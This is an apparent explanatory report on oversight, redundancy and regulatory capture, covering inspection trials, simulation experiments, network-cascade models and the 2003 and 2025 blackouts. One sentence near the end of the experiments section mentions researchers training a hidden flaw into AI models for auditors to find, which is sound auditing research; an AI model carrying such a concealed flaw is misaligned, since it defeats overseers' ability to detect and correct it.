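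Shared blind spots lead to common-cause failures, which also occur in hardware. Downer describes a Boeing 747 that lost all four engines when it flew into a cloud of volcanic ash in 1982. Airlines had considered this so unlikely that they taught pilots to treat signs of it as an instrument fault. In 1996, the guidance computer of the first Ariane 5 rocket and its identical backup shut down within milliseconds of each other because both received a number too large for them to handle. People can also be the common cause. One maintenance crew serviced all three engines of a Lockheed L-1011 and left the same seals out of each. Airlines that fly twin-engined aircraft over wide oceans must now use different people when the same job is done on both engines.

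The usual remedy is to have separate teams design the backup differently. According to Downer, experiments suggest that this makes systems safer than identical duplicates would, but less safe than fully independent parts would. Designers with similar training who receive the same specification tend to produce similar designs, and some conditions are hard for any design to handle. The same is probably true of reviewers, so two auditing firms that hire from the same engineering schools are less independent than their separate contracts suggest.

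Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, separates failures that one part induces in another from failures with a common external cause. The distinction is useful for review because the remedies differ. If the second reviewer tends to follow the first one's report, both can write their opinions before comparing them, but this won't help if they rely on the same faulty manual.

An organisation could try to measure how much its reviewers' blind spots overlap by planting known faults in the designs under review. With 200 dangerous designs, three independent reviewers would jointly miss fewer than one on average, while reviewers with the shared blind spot would miss about ten. But the test's designers can plant only faults they know about, so the test won't find a blind spot they share with the reviewers.

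### When added safeguards backfire

Scott Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, argued that extra safeguards can increase the danger they are meant to reduce. The discussion so far has allowed for an extra reviewer who catches none of the dangerous designs, but not for one who makes things worse. Sagan wrote after the September 11, 2001 attacks, when experts were urging Congress to put more guards at American nuclear facilities, and he gave three ways in which extra safeguards could increase the danger.

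A part added as a backup can bring down the whole system. Downer illustrates this with an imaginary aircraft that can fly on one engine. Each engine has a one in ten chance of failing during a flight, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. With two engines, the chance of disaster is 2.8 per cent. With four, it is 3.9 per cent, because the extra engines raise the risk of an explosion by more than they lower the risk of losing all power. The equivalent among guards is an insider who works for the attackers. If each guard has a 1 per cent chance of working for the attackers, a force of five has a 5 per cent chance of containing at least one such insider, and a force of 20 has an 18 per cent chance.

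Another is shirking, in which people relax because they expect a colleague to do the work. *Redundancy and Reliability*, a short formal paper, shows that adding redundancy can make a system less reliable if it leads to free-riding. For example, two independent reviewers who each miss 10 per cent of dangerous designs together let through 1 per cent. If a third joins and all three start missing 25 per cent, they let through 1.6 per cent. Reviewers may also relax for good reason. In the models Sah describes, a reviewer who knows that others must also approve a project typically does best to apply a lower standard than one whose approval is final.

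Sagan's remaining mechanism is overcompensation, in which people who feel safer take more risks. Downer suggests that NASA's confidence in a backup seal contributed to the decision to launch Challenger.

These mechanisms are plausible, but their importance depends on how strong they are. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, showed how much Sagan's result depended on the numbers he assumed. In Sagan's illustration of shirking, a single guard is 75 per cent effective, and each extra guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn instead multiplied every guard's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95 for each extra guard. The table gives the chance that at least one guard succeeds, assuming they succeed or fail independently.

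| Guards | Subtract 15 points | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Whether six guards are useless or nearly perfect depends on the assumption used. Bunn finds subtraction, the assumption that makes them useless, less plausible, because many facilities employ large guard forces and their managers evidently do not think six guards are worthless. He adds that a larger force may be braver, because guards at some American plants said they would probably run from an attack they had no hope of defeating. A larger force can also assign two people to every critical task, which makes an insider less dangerous. But hurried hiring can mean tired guards and weaker background checks. Nobody had published data on the strength of any of these effects, so Bunn proposed collecting some from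 mock attacks. Even those data would probably understate shirking, since guards know when a test is under way.

Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, put Sagan's three mechanisms into a computer simulation and found support for two of them. An earlier conference version gives the equations. In the model, a country starts with eight guards but needs ten. Officials notice the gap after a delay and hire more. Without side effects, security rises to the desired level and stays there. But if infiltration becomes more likely as the number of guards grows beyond what their supervisors can control, security improves for a while and then falls. Officials respond by hiring still more guards, which makes the problem worse until the money runs out.

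In the simulation, shirking alone made security more expensive but did not make the system backfire. On the assumed figures, it took about 17 guards to do the work of ten, and having to hire more people made infiltration worse. Overcompensation alone did not cause a backfire either, but managers kept opening risky facilities until the system was close to its limit. When supervision grew along with the guard force, security reached the desired level.

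A simulation like this shows only what follows from its assumptions, not how real guards behave. In this model, each guard's effectiveness levels off at 55 per cent of normal however large the force is, and Ghaffarzadegan notes that the result for shirking holds as long as effectiveness does not fall towards zero. So the disagreement between Sagan's illustration and the simulation is the one Bunn had already identified, and only measurement can settle it.

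### An overseer who depends on reports

All these reviewers and guards can inspect what they are checking, but an overseer often sees only what the operator chooses to show. Economists call this a principal–agent problem. The principal (the overseer) wants the agent (the operator) to behave in a certain way but can't observe everything the agent does or knows.

Suppose an operator discovers a fault that would cost $2 million to repair, and an inspector has a 10 per cent chance of finding it unaided. If she finds it, the operator must pay a fine as well as the repair. Leaving aside the risk of an accident, the operator saves money by keeping quiet unless the fine exceeds $18 million. If the whole firm is worth $15 million, no fine will be large enough. An inspector with the same legal powers who understood the plant well enough to find the fault half the time could deter concealment with a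 fine of just over $2 million. If the law punishes only the concealment of known faults, raising the fine also gives the firm a reason not to look for them.

Adding layers of review does not help when none of the reviewers receives the relevant fact. Three inspectors who read the same file will all miss whatever it leaves out. This can happen without anyone lying, because a file can describe every part accurately and still omit a link between them.

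Within the firm, any manager can stop a warning on its way up, just as any manager in a hierarchy can reject a project. If each of four managers passes on 80 per cent of justified warnings, only 41 per cent reach the top. Suppose the engineer can also write to a safety officer outside that chain, who passes on 80 per cent. If the two routes fail independently, 88 per cent of justified warnings get through. An organisation may therefore want to require several people's approval for a dangerous project while letting any one of them raise the alarm.

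### Two routes to capture

An overseer can have good information and still serve the operator. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit, because the stakes are concentrated in the industry and spread thinly across the public. If a safety rule costs one firm $10 million and is worth $20 to each of a million people, the rule is worth twice what it costs. But the firm will hire lawyers and lobbyists to fight it, and hardly anyone will spend an afternoon defending it for $20. Officials may also hope for a job in the industry later. Stigler's evidence came from areas such as truck weight limits and occupational licensing, where the industry wanted protection from competitors. This evidence applies only partly to safety, since an airline or a reactor operator also has much to lose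 from an accident.

Capture can also happen to an official who wants nothing from the industry. If only the firm's engineers understand the product, she has to use their models and ask them what the test results mean. She may also let them do some of the checking, as American aviation authorities do when they delegate certification work to employees of aircraft manufacturers. She may be honest and still reach the firm's conclusions because she can't check them independently.

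In the formula for shared blind spots, capture by interest raises *m* for the affected reviewers, because they let through designs they know to be dangerous. Dependence raises *s*. If all three reviewers take every judgement from the firm's own analysis, *s* is 1, and together they let through 10 per cent of dangerous designs, as many as one reviewer would alone.

The remedies can conflict. A ban on hiring from the industry removes a temptation, but it also keeps out many of the people who know how the technology works. Rotating inspectors between plants stops them from becoming too friendly with the staff, but it also stops them from learning any plant well. A regulator that depends on the firm for knowledge needs other ways to get it, such as its own laboratory, access to raw measurements, and salaries good enough to keep specialists.

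Agreement between a regulator and a firm doesn't prove either kind of capture, because the firm may be right. A better test is for the regulator to pick a few approvals at random and have its own staff redo the analysis from the raw data. If the staff regularly reach a different answer and their superiors ignore it, capture by interest is the more likely explanation. If nobody on the staff can do the analysis, the regulator depends on the firm, whatever its legal powers.

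## Experiments on inspection and on understanding

A regulator is better placed when its staff can check a firm's analysis, but measuring how much difference better checking makes requires an experiment. Economists have run a few such experiments by randomly choosing which firms an inspector visits or who pays the auditor. Psychologists and management researchers have put people in charge of simulated towns and supply chains to see how well they understand systems whose parts affect each other.

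### Safety inspections chosen by lot

Inspectors tend to go where the danger is greatest, which can make inspection look harmful. It can also make inspection look better than it is, because a workplace that has just had an unusually bad year will probably improve the next year whether or not anyone inspects it. *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014), which concerns the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration, warns that studies can get highly inaccurate results even when they statistically match inspected workplaces with uninspected ones.

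California's safety agency randomly picks some workplaces in high-injury industries to inspect. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these with 409 similar workplaces that the agency had not picked. Relative to the others, the inspected workplaces had a 9.4 per cent fall in injury rates (95 per cent confidence interval about 2 to 18 per cent) and a 26 per cent fall in the cost of injuries (interval about 8 to 51 per cent). The researchers found no sign that inspected firms lost jobs or sales, or were more likely to close.

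The inspected workplaces were chosen at random, but the comparison group was not. The US Department of Labor's review of the study, also titled *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, explains that the researchers did not have the list from which the agency had drawn, so they matched each inspected firm with an uninspected one in the same industry and region. Some of the uninspected firms may have been on the list but not visited, because inspectors had some discretion. The review therefore classes the study as nonexperimental and rates its evidence as moderate. It adds that injuries had followed similar trends in both groups before the inspections, which makes a large bias less likely.

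In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) compared the team's analysis to that of a clinical trial and claimed that inspections save employers billions of dollars a year. The comparison is slightly too generous, because in a clinical trial chance also selects the control group. The claimed savings are uncertain too, since the reduction in costs could be anywhere from 8 to 51 per cent.

The same researchers later studied a federal programme that did choose at random among eligible workplaces. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* describes the programme as aimed at workplaces with two to four times the national injury rate. Johnson, Levine and Toffel's *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (2023) reports that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a fall of 9 per cent, which is close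 to the Californian figure.

They also estimated that the agency could have prevented about twice as many injuries with the same number of inspections by inspecting where a statistical model predicted the most injuries. Such a model learns from past records and does not need a theory of why people get hurt. For a hazard with a long record, knowing the outcomes may therefore be enough to make oversight much more effective.

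### Auditors whom the polluter pays

In the Indian state of Gujarat, one pollution board is responsible for about 20,000 industrial plants. Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, who visits three times a year and measures what comes out of the chimneys and drains. The rules looked strict. Audit teams needed scientific qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the board could disqualify anyone who filed false reports.

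But each plant chose its auditor and paid the fee. Plants and auditors said a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, less than the cost of taking the measurements. An auditor known for leniency could expect more work, and one who found violations could expect to lose the client.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement on 473 plants over two years. Chance put 233 of them into the new system, which had four features:

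- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), nearly twice the usual price and enough to cover the work.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random fifth of the measurements, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'.

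Near the end of the trial, the engineers also repeated measurements at plants still under the old system. The table shows the share of plants whose chimney dust and soot measured 75 to 100 per cent of the legal limit. An auditor who wanted to make a plant look legal without attracting attention would choose a figure in that range.

| System | Auditors' readings | Engineers' readings |
|---|---|---|
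| Plant chooses and pays | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants were within the limit for this pollutant, while the engineers found 59 per cent above it. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as legal. The new system cut that share by 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly at the plants in the new one, so differences between auditors can't explain the improvement.

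The plants responded by polluting less. Six months after the last audit, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the new system than in the old. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of that difference, which falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the most extreme readings. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the reductions came mostly from plants far above it. Those plants risked the board's harshest penalties, which it reserved for extreme violations. In the year before the trial, the board had cut off the water or electricity of about a tenth of the plants in the study.

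The trial tested the four changes as one package, so it can't show which of them mattered most. Reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own, but its timing was not randomized. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on each other. For example, if plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable even with rechecks.

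### Twice as many inspections

The same board took part in another trial at about the same time, which added inspections at plants picked at random rather than by the board. J-PAL's summary, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, reports that 481 of 960 highly polluting plants were assigned to extra inspections. Each was to get at least one visit in the first quarter of the year, with a 66 per cent chance of another in each later quarter, or about three a year. Inspectors visited these plants more than twice as often as the other 479.

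*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports that the extra random inspections raised compliance only slightly. The researchers explain that the extra inspectors went to the wrong plants. When the board chose for itself, half the plants got fewer than one visit a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest might get ten. The random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits the board chose. The researchers estimate, using a model fitted to the trial's data, that an inspection the board assigns reduces pollution three times as much as one assigned at random. By that estimate, doubling the number of visits by adding random ones adds only a third of the reduction that the existing visits achieve.

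The researchers measured the slight rise in compliance directly, but the threefold figure depends on their model's assumptions about how the board chooses plants and how plants respond. They also conclude that the board chose plants skillfully despite having poor information about pollution, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions further.

The two Gujarat trials involved the same regulator, with the same power to close plants. Compliance rose little in either, so their results differ less than they may seem to. The auditor trial mainly succeeded in reducing pollution from very dirty plants. Honest audits exposed plants that the regulator was willing to punish severely, whereas many of the extra inspections in the other trial were of plants that it would probably have left alone anyway.

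Auditors under the old system were already qualified to measure pollution, though they sometimes skipped the measurements. The new system gave them an incentive to report honestly. In the terms used earlier for layers of review, it reduced capture by interest and left the auditors' knowledge much as it was. The extra inspections added visits by officials whom the plants did not pay, but did not help the board concentrate on the worst offenders.

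Neither trial shows what technical understanding would have added. The engineers who repeated the measurements needed to know how to sample smoke and water, but not how one part of a factory affects another. The researchers assigned extra inspections separately among plants with the old audits and plants with the new ones, which could in principle show whether better audits make inspections more effective. But the auditor trial's pollution result excludes the plants that also got extra inspections.

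### The beer distribution game

Measuring chimney emissions is easier than predicting a system whose effects take weeks to appear. Researchers have studied that kind of prediction with the beer distribution game, in which four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, every player fills the orders of the player below and sends an order to the player above (the factory orders its own production). Holding a case of beer costs 50 cents a week, and owing one to a customer costs a dollar. An order takes two weeks to reach the supplier, and the beer takes two more to arrive. In the standard version, customers buy 4 cases a week for the first four weeks and 8 cases a week after that.

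This change alone causes large swings in orders and stocks, and the swings grow from the retailer up to the factory. Costs in the original experiment were almost ten times the lowest possible. Sterman (1987), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, found that most players blamed outside events for swings that they and their teammates had caused.

Sterman explained the players' orders with a simple rule:

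orders = expected sales + *a* × (target stock − actual stock) + *b* × (target on order − actual on order)

Orders can't fall below zero. The number *a* measures how strongly a player reacts to a shortage on the shelf, and *b* measures how much he accounts for beer he has ordered but not yet received. Players tended to neglect the beer on order. Sterman compares them to a diner who is still hungry and so orders another meal every time the waiter passes.

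Suppose a shopkeeper with steady sales is 10 cases of beer short, deliveries take four weeks, and *a* is 1. If he ignores what is on order, he asks for 10 extra cases in each of the four weeks before the first delivery, and ends up with 40 when he needed 10. If he gives beer on order half the weight he gives a shortage on the shelf, he orders 10, 5, 2.5 and 1.25 extra cases, or nearly 19. He orders 10 and stops only if he counts everything on order. His supplier sees demand rise and then collapse for no obvious reason, and may make the same mistake on a larger scale.

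Players in the standard game don't know how much customers will order, so some overordering might be sensible. Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, reduced that uncertainty by telling 44 business students that weekly demand was equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 8, and kept this information on a board in front of them throughout. Orders still varied more at each step up the chain, and players still gave too little weight to beer on order.

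Another 44 students could also see how much stock every member of their team had. They still neglected beer they had ordered but not yet received, and the orders of players near the customer varied about as much as before. But orders from players nearer the factory became much steadier, probably because those players could now see shortages coming and prepare for them.

In the theory that Croson and Donohue discuss, the best policies for this version of the game have each player order what the player below just ordered. A beginner or a computer could follow that rule, and swings in orders would not grow along the chain. One of the paper's referees took the results as an argument for automatic ordering. But someone has to know when the rule applies. In the standard version, a retailer who began with 12 cases and copied customer demand would sell 4 more cases than he received in each of the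 four weeks after demand doubled, and would then owe his customers at least 4 cases for the rest of the game.

Practical experience does not guarantee better play. Croson and Donohue ran an informal version of the game with 20 members of a logistics managers' association, some of whom already knew it, and got results consistent with those from students. In a database of more than 270 players, managers and students from agriculture and natural resources did worse than players in an early study.

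Repetition may help more. In two experiments, Fu and Gonzalez found that performance in the beer game improved significantly with repeated practice. Sterman had suggested that players who blame outside events will find it hard to learn from their mistakes. Fu and Gonzalez dispute a stronger claim, which they attribute to him and others, that people lack the mental capacity to handle dynamic systems. People may still do poorly on a first attempt, and someone in charge of a new technology may have only one attempt.

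### Running a town

In an experiment that the psychologist Dietrich Dörner describes in *The Logic of Failure* (1989), 12 people took charge of Tanaland, an imaginary African region, for ten simulated years. They could clear land, dig wells, improve medical care and do almost anything else they liked. Most of them soon increased the food supply and reduced disease. The population then grew faster than the food supply, and famine followed. Each measure worked as intended on its own, but the participants had not worked out how the measures would interact.

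In another experiment, 48 people each served as mayor of Lohhausen, a simulated town of about 3,700 inhabitants. They had nearly dictatorial powers and were told only to look after the town's welfare. Some towns prospered and others went bankrupt. The better mayors made more decisions, asked more often why things happened, and tested their guesses. The worse ones tended to treat guesses as facts and to jump from one problem to another.

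The size of these mistakes is harder to judge than in the beer game, where players' costs can be compared with the lowest possible cost. Nobody knows the best way to run Lohhausen, and the scores depend on how the researchers thought a town works. A participant who understood real towns well could do badly because the program left something out.

Dörner found that people who had studied feedback or methods of weighing up decisions thought the course had helped them, but they ran the town no better than people who had taken a course in creative thinking. Experience seemed to matter more than instruction, since business executives did better than students in another of his simulations. But the executives may instead have done better because of the qualities that had made them executives.

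Dörner's group also reported almost no connection between success in Lohhausen and scores on intelligence tests, which suggested that managing a complex system takes a separate skill. Later work does not support such a sharp division. In *Complex Problem Solving and Intelligence* (2015), Stadler, Becker and colleagues combined 47 studies and found an average correlation of about 0.43 between intelligence and performance on tasks of this general kind, which leaves about four-fifths of the variation unexplained. Some of the rest may be skill at controlling systems, and some is surely measurement error.

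### Errors about accumulation

People also go wrong on problems with no hidden links and no delays. A stock is a quantity that accumulates, such as water in a bath, and flows are the rates at which it fills and drains. The stock rises whenever the inflow is larger than the outflow, even if the inflow is falling. In this example, people enter and leave a shop that starts empty:

| Minute | People entering | People leaving | In the shop afterwards |
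|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 20 | 8 | 17 |
| 3 | 12 | 10 | 19 |
| 4 | 6 | 12 | 13 |

A store can be fullest some time after the most people enter, because it keeps filling as long as more people enter than leave. Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman tested whether people understand this in *Why Don't Well-Educated Adults Understand Accumulation?* (2009), using a graph of people entering and leaving a department store. Nearly all the graduate students they tested could say when the most people entered and when the most left. Fewer than half could say when the store was fullest, and only about 30 per cent could say when it was emptiest. Many picked the moment when the most people were entering, or when the gap between entering and leaving was widest. The researchers call this the correlation heuristic, the assumption that a stock should move in the same way as its flows.

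The same mistake affects opinions about policy. Sterman and Linda Booth Sweeney asked graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to sketch the emissions and removals that would make carbon dioxide in the atmosphere rise and then level off. Carbon dioxide levels off only when emissions equal removals, but 84 per cent of the students drew curves that would not have this effect. Nearly two-thirds thought that the level could hold steady while emissions stayed above removals.

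Operators of an overheating reactor face the same problem. Heat builds up as long as the reaction produces more than the cooling water removes. If the shortage of cooling water shrinks from 20 litres a second to 10, an operator may feel the danger is passing, although the reactor is still getting hotter.

Researchers disagree about how deep this misunderstanding goes. Cronin and his colleagues concluded that trouble reading graphs, unfamiliar settings and lack of motivation could not explain the errors. But in *Improving Stock-Flow Reasoning with Verbal Formats* (2015), Fischer, Degen and Funke got better answers when they put the information into words. Some people may therefore understand accumulation but fail to recognise it in a graph. That would still be a concern in a control room full of graphs, but it would be easier to fix. Sterman reported in 2010 that training also helped. MIT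 students answered better after a half-semester course on how such systems behave.

### Rare accidents and trained crews

The inspection trials could measure an effect because injuries and pollution are common. Suppose that a type of plant has one disaster per 1,000 years of operation and that inspection prevents half of them. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect that large by the usual statistical standard, researchers would have to wait for about 46 disasters among the uninspected plants. With 400 plants in each group, that would take 115 years. To detect a reduction of 9.4 per cent, as in California, they would need about 1,700 disasters.

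Researchers could count leaks and minor faults instead, but these may have different causes from disasters. An inspector who makes sure that machines have guards and workers wear goggles will prevent many injuries, but may know nothing about a shared cooling pipe. The results from California and Gujarat are therefore good evidence about hazards that an inspector can see or measure at one site, but weak evidence about hazards that arise only when several parts fail together.

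The laboratory results have the opposite weakness. They concern interactions between parts, but most of the participants had never managed the system before. Croson and Donohue told their players not to communicate, whereas a reactor crew would talk constantly. Crews also have alarms, written procedures and colleagues on call, and many rehearse emergencies on simulators. Since practice improves play in the beer game, rehearsal probably helps crews too. But they can rehearse only the faults someone thought to program, so they may face a new combination of faults with little more preparation than the students had.

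None of these experiments gave some inspectors a better understanding of the technology than others and then counted the dangers each group found. Researchers could safely run such a trial in a simulated plant. They could hide faults in it, including some that appear only when two units run together, and give half the inspectors a drawing of the links between units but no extra authority. Some researchers have begun to run similar tests on AI models by training a hidden flaw into a model and asking teams of auditors to find it.

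## Models of interdependence in finance and power grids

Outside the laboratory, electrical engineers and financial supervisors have tried hardest to model interdependence. Power grids and banking systems each consist of many firms that can unintentionally cause one another to fail. Both have failed on a large scale since 2000, and the failures give some evidence of what the models left out and how useful a model is to people who can't give orders.

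### How failures pass between networks

A power station needs computers to control it, and the computers need electricity. In *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009) model two networks that depend on each other in this way. The networks, A and B, have the same number of nodes, and links join the nodes within each network at random. Every node in A also has one partner in B, and neither can work without the other. A node also stops working if it loses its connection to the main body of its own network.

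A cascade then goes through these steps:

1. An accident destroys some of the nodes in A, and their partners in B fail.
2. The losses leave other nodes in A with no route to A's main body. They fail, and so do their partners in B.
3. B's links run differently from A's, so B breaks up in different places. More nodes in B fail, along with their partners in A.
4. The damage passes back and forth until no more nodes lose their connection or until nothing is left.

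A random network whose nodes have an average of *k* links keeps a large connected cluster as long as more than 1/*k* of its nodes survive an accident. Buldyrev and colleagues calculated that the threshold for two interdependent networks is 2.4554/*k*. With an average of four links per node, a single network falls apart only after losing 75 per cent of its nodes, but an interdependent pair collapses when an accident destroys about 39 per cent of the nodes in one network.

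The pair also collapses much more suddenly than a single network, whose main body shrinks gradually to nothing as the accident gets larger. In the pair, about 31 per cent of the nodes still work if the accident is just below the threshold, and none work if it is just above. The table follows two accidents through the model's equations, with four links per node.

| Stage of the cascade | Working after 35% destroyed | Working after 40% destroyed |
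|---|---|---|
| Start | 65% | 60% |
| 2 | 51% | 43% |
| 4 | 47% | 36% |
| 8 | 46% | 30% |
| 12 | 46% | 22% |
| 15 | 46% | 0% |

After the larger accident, losses fall from about nine percentage points in the second stage to less than two in the eighth, then rise again. An operator could easily mistake the slow period for recovery. In simulations very close to the threshold, some pairs of networks stabilized after such a slow period, while others broke up completely.

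Studying each network separately can lead to the wrong design. A single network survives random failures better if a few of its nodes have very many links. Buldyrev and colleagues found that this structure makes interdependent networks more vulnerable to random failures, because a well-connected node in one network may depend on a poorly connected node in the other.

The model exaggerates how much real networks depend on each other, since many control centres and telephone exchanges have batteries or generators. Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin showed in 2010 that if enough nodes can function without a partner, the collapse becomes gradual. A regulator could therefore make a sudden collapse less likely by requiring batteries, even if it couldn't predict how any particular cascade would unfold.

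### The shape of a grid and its physics

In this model a node works if it has the right connections, but a power line can fail while fully connected because it is carrying too much current. Current spreads over all available routes, not just the nearest ones, according to physical laws.

In 2009, Wang and Rong published a model of the US grid and argued that attacks on substations carrying little power could cause disproportionately large failures. The claim alarmed officials and was reported in the *New York Times*. In their model, a failed node's load moves to its nearest neighbours. Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, give a small example in which the current instead flows through more distant nodes, and one of the neighbours ends up carrying nothing.

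They then simulated attacks on 40 areas of the eastern US grid, disabling up to ten nodes at a time, and measured the damage in three ways. The worst attack was on nodes that lie on many shortest paths when damage was measured by the average distance between nodes, and on the nodes with the most links when it was measured by how many generators each node could still reach. In a model that included the physics of current, the worst attack was on the nodes carrying the most power. Disabling the top ten cut off 72 per cent of demand on average, compared with 20 per cent for ten random nodes and 5 per cent for the ten carrying the least power.

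Lost connections poorly predicted the size of individual blackouts. The correlation was 0.477, so lost connections account for less than a quarter of the variation in blackout size, and many disturbances that broke few connections still caused very large blackouts. A regulator who relied only on a map of the lines could easily spend money protecting the wrong substations.

Hines and colleagues compared their simulated blackouts with other models, not with real blackouts. Their own model is also simplified. It uses a standard approximation that treats voltage as constant, so it cannot represent a blackout that begins with a voltage problem. Voltage was a weak point in Ohio in 2003 and the main problem in Spain in 2025.

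### Ohio, August 2003

North American grid operators must always keep the system able to survive the loss of any one component and, after a loss, be ready for the next within 30 minutes. The grid in northern Ohio still met that standard at 15:05 on 14 August 2003. Investigators later tested more than 800 possible single failures and found that it could have withstood any one of them.

Then a major line belonging to the utility FirstEnergy touched a tree and disconnected. A large generating unit had already shut down at 13:31, and with both out of service the grid could no longer survive every further failure. FirstEnergy's operators were unaware of this, because they didn't know the line was out. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) explains that their alarm software had stalled at about 14:14, and nobody in the control room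 realised it for more than an hour. The computer running the software failed at 14:41. A backup took over, but it inherited the stalled software and failed 13 minutes later. Technicians knew the computers were failing and restarted one of them, but did not check with the operators that the alarms worked.

The rest of the computer system was still sending accurate data to neighbouring organisations, some of which phoned to ask about lines that seemed to be out. The operators discounted these calls because they conflicted with their own out-of-date information. The Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO) was supposed to watch over the whole region, but its model of the grid lacked current data on a line in another company's area and did not work properly until 16:04.

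By then two more major FirstEnergy lines had hit trees. Another overloaded line disconnected at 16:05:57, and about six minutes later much of the north-eastern United States and Ontario had no power. The blackout affected about 50 million people and cost the United States between $4 billion and $10 billion. Québec was almost entirely unaffected because its main connections to the rest of the grid convert the current, which makes it harder for disturbances to pass through. These connections make the grid closer to what Simon called nearly decomposable, but they also prevent neighbouring grids from supporting each other instantly.

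FirstEnergy had the authority and the means to prevent the blackout. According to the investigators' simulations, cutting off about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 16:05 would probably have been enough, compared with the 61,800 megawatts eventually lost. The company also had software for checking the effects of the next failure, but did not routinely use it. It had not done the long-term studies that would have shown how vulnerable the Cleveland area was to unstable voltage.

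Oversight was just as weak. The North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC) identified seven violations of its rules, four by FirstEnergy and the others by MISO and another regional coordinator. But the industry drafted and voted on those rules, and NERC could not punish anyone who broke them. Some of the rules were so vague that FirstEnergy could interpret them to allow inadequate practices. The regional council never independently reviewed FirstEnergy's voltage limits, and MISO lacked a signed agreement giving it full authority over the company.

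The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's first recommendation was mandatory rules with substantial penalties, which it thought might have averted the start of the blackout. Such rules could plausibly have kept trees away from the power lines, because trimming branches doesn't require a model of the grid and an inspector can see whether a company has done it. But to correct the voltage limits, an overseer with the power to impose fines would still have needed engineers who could tell that the limits were wrong.

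### From voluntary to mandatory rules

Congress made grid reliability standards mandatory in the Energy Policy Act of August 2005. In *Mandatory Reliability Standards for the Bulk-Power System* (2007), the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approved 83 of the 107 standards that NERC had proposed, including one on trees near power lines. The approved standards became enforceable on 18 June 2007, according to Troutman's *The Brief History of Mandatory Reliability Standards*.

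NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025) reports that transmission outages are becoming shorter and less severe. But NERC is assessing its own work, and we can't tell from the trend how much of the improvement is due to penalties and how much to better equipment. The absence of another blackout like that of 2003 is also weak evidence that the rules work. The previous blackout of comparable reach in the north-east was in 1965, 38 years earlier. If such blackouts happen at random, once every 38 years on average, the chance of having none in the 19 years after June 2007 is about 60 per cent, even if the rules do nothing.

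Mandatory rules also cover only the dangers written into them. During extreme cold in February 2021, Texas utilities cut power to parts of the natural-gas system, which then delivered less fuel to power stations. Buldyrev and colleagues had modelled this kind of mutual dependence. After a similar episode in 2011, federal staff had recommended that companies protect their equipment against cold, but no mandatory standard required it.

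### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power in the most severe European blackout for more than 20 years. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the European association of grid operators, describes it as the first in Europe caused by excessive voltage.

Voltage tends to rise on long lines that carry little power. Generators and devices called shunt reactors can hold it down by absorbing reactive power. But a generator disconnects if the voltage gets too high. It then stops absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rises further and more generators disconnect. Three groups of Spanish generators, with a combined output of about 2,000 megawatts, disconnected between 12:32:57 and 12:33:17. Four seconds later, Spain lost its alternating-current connections with France and Morocco.

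Some of the operators' measures to protect the grid had made excessive voltage more likely. Earlier that day, power flows had begun to oscillate, and operators calmed them using a procedure the French and Spanish grid companies had agreed in advance. This worked, but it reduced the power on some lines, which raised the voltage. Staff had also disconnected shunt reactors, which lower voltage, when the oscillations caused it to drop, and had to reconnect them by hand. At 12:32, only about 58 per cent of the reactors' capacity was in use. Automatic systems finally cut off customers, which helps when generation is short but cannot correct excessive voltage.

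Unlike the American utilities of 2003, Spanish generators already had binding requirements, but many protection settings did not meet them or did not suit the grid's needs. Some conventional power stations absorbed less reactive power than they should have and were not penalized. Most solar and wind plants kept their reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, so they did nothing to counter a rise in voltage. Industry associations quoted by Strategic Energy say the law did not allow renewable plants to help control voltage. Spain changed the rule six weeks after the blackout. The associations had an interest in blaming the rule, but the expert panel also called for regulatory frameworks to adapt.

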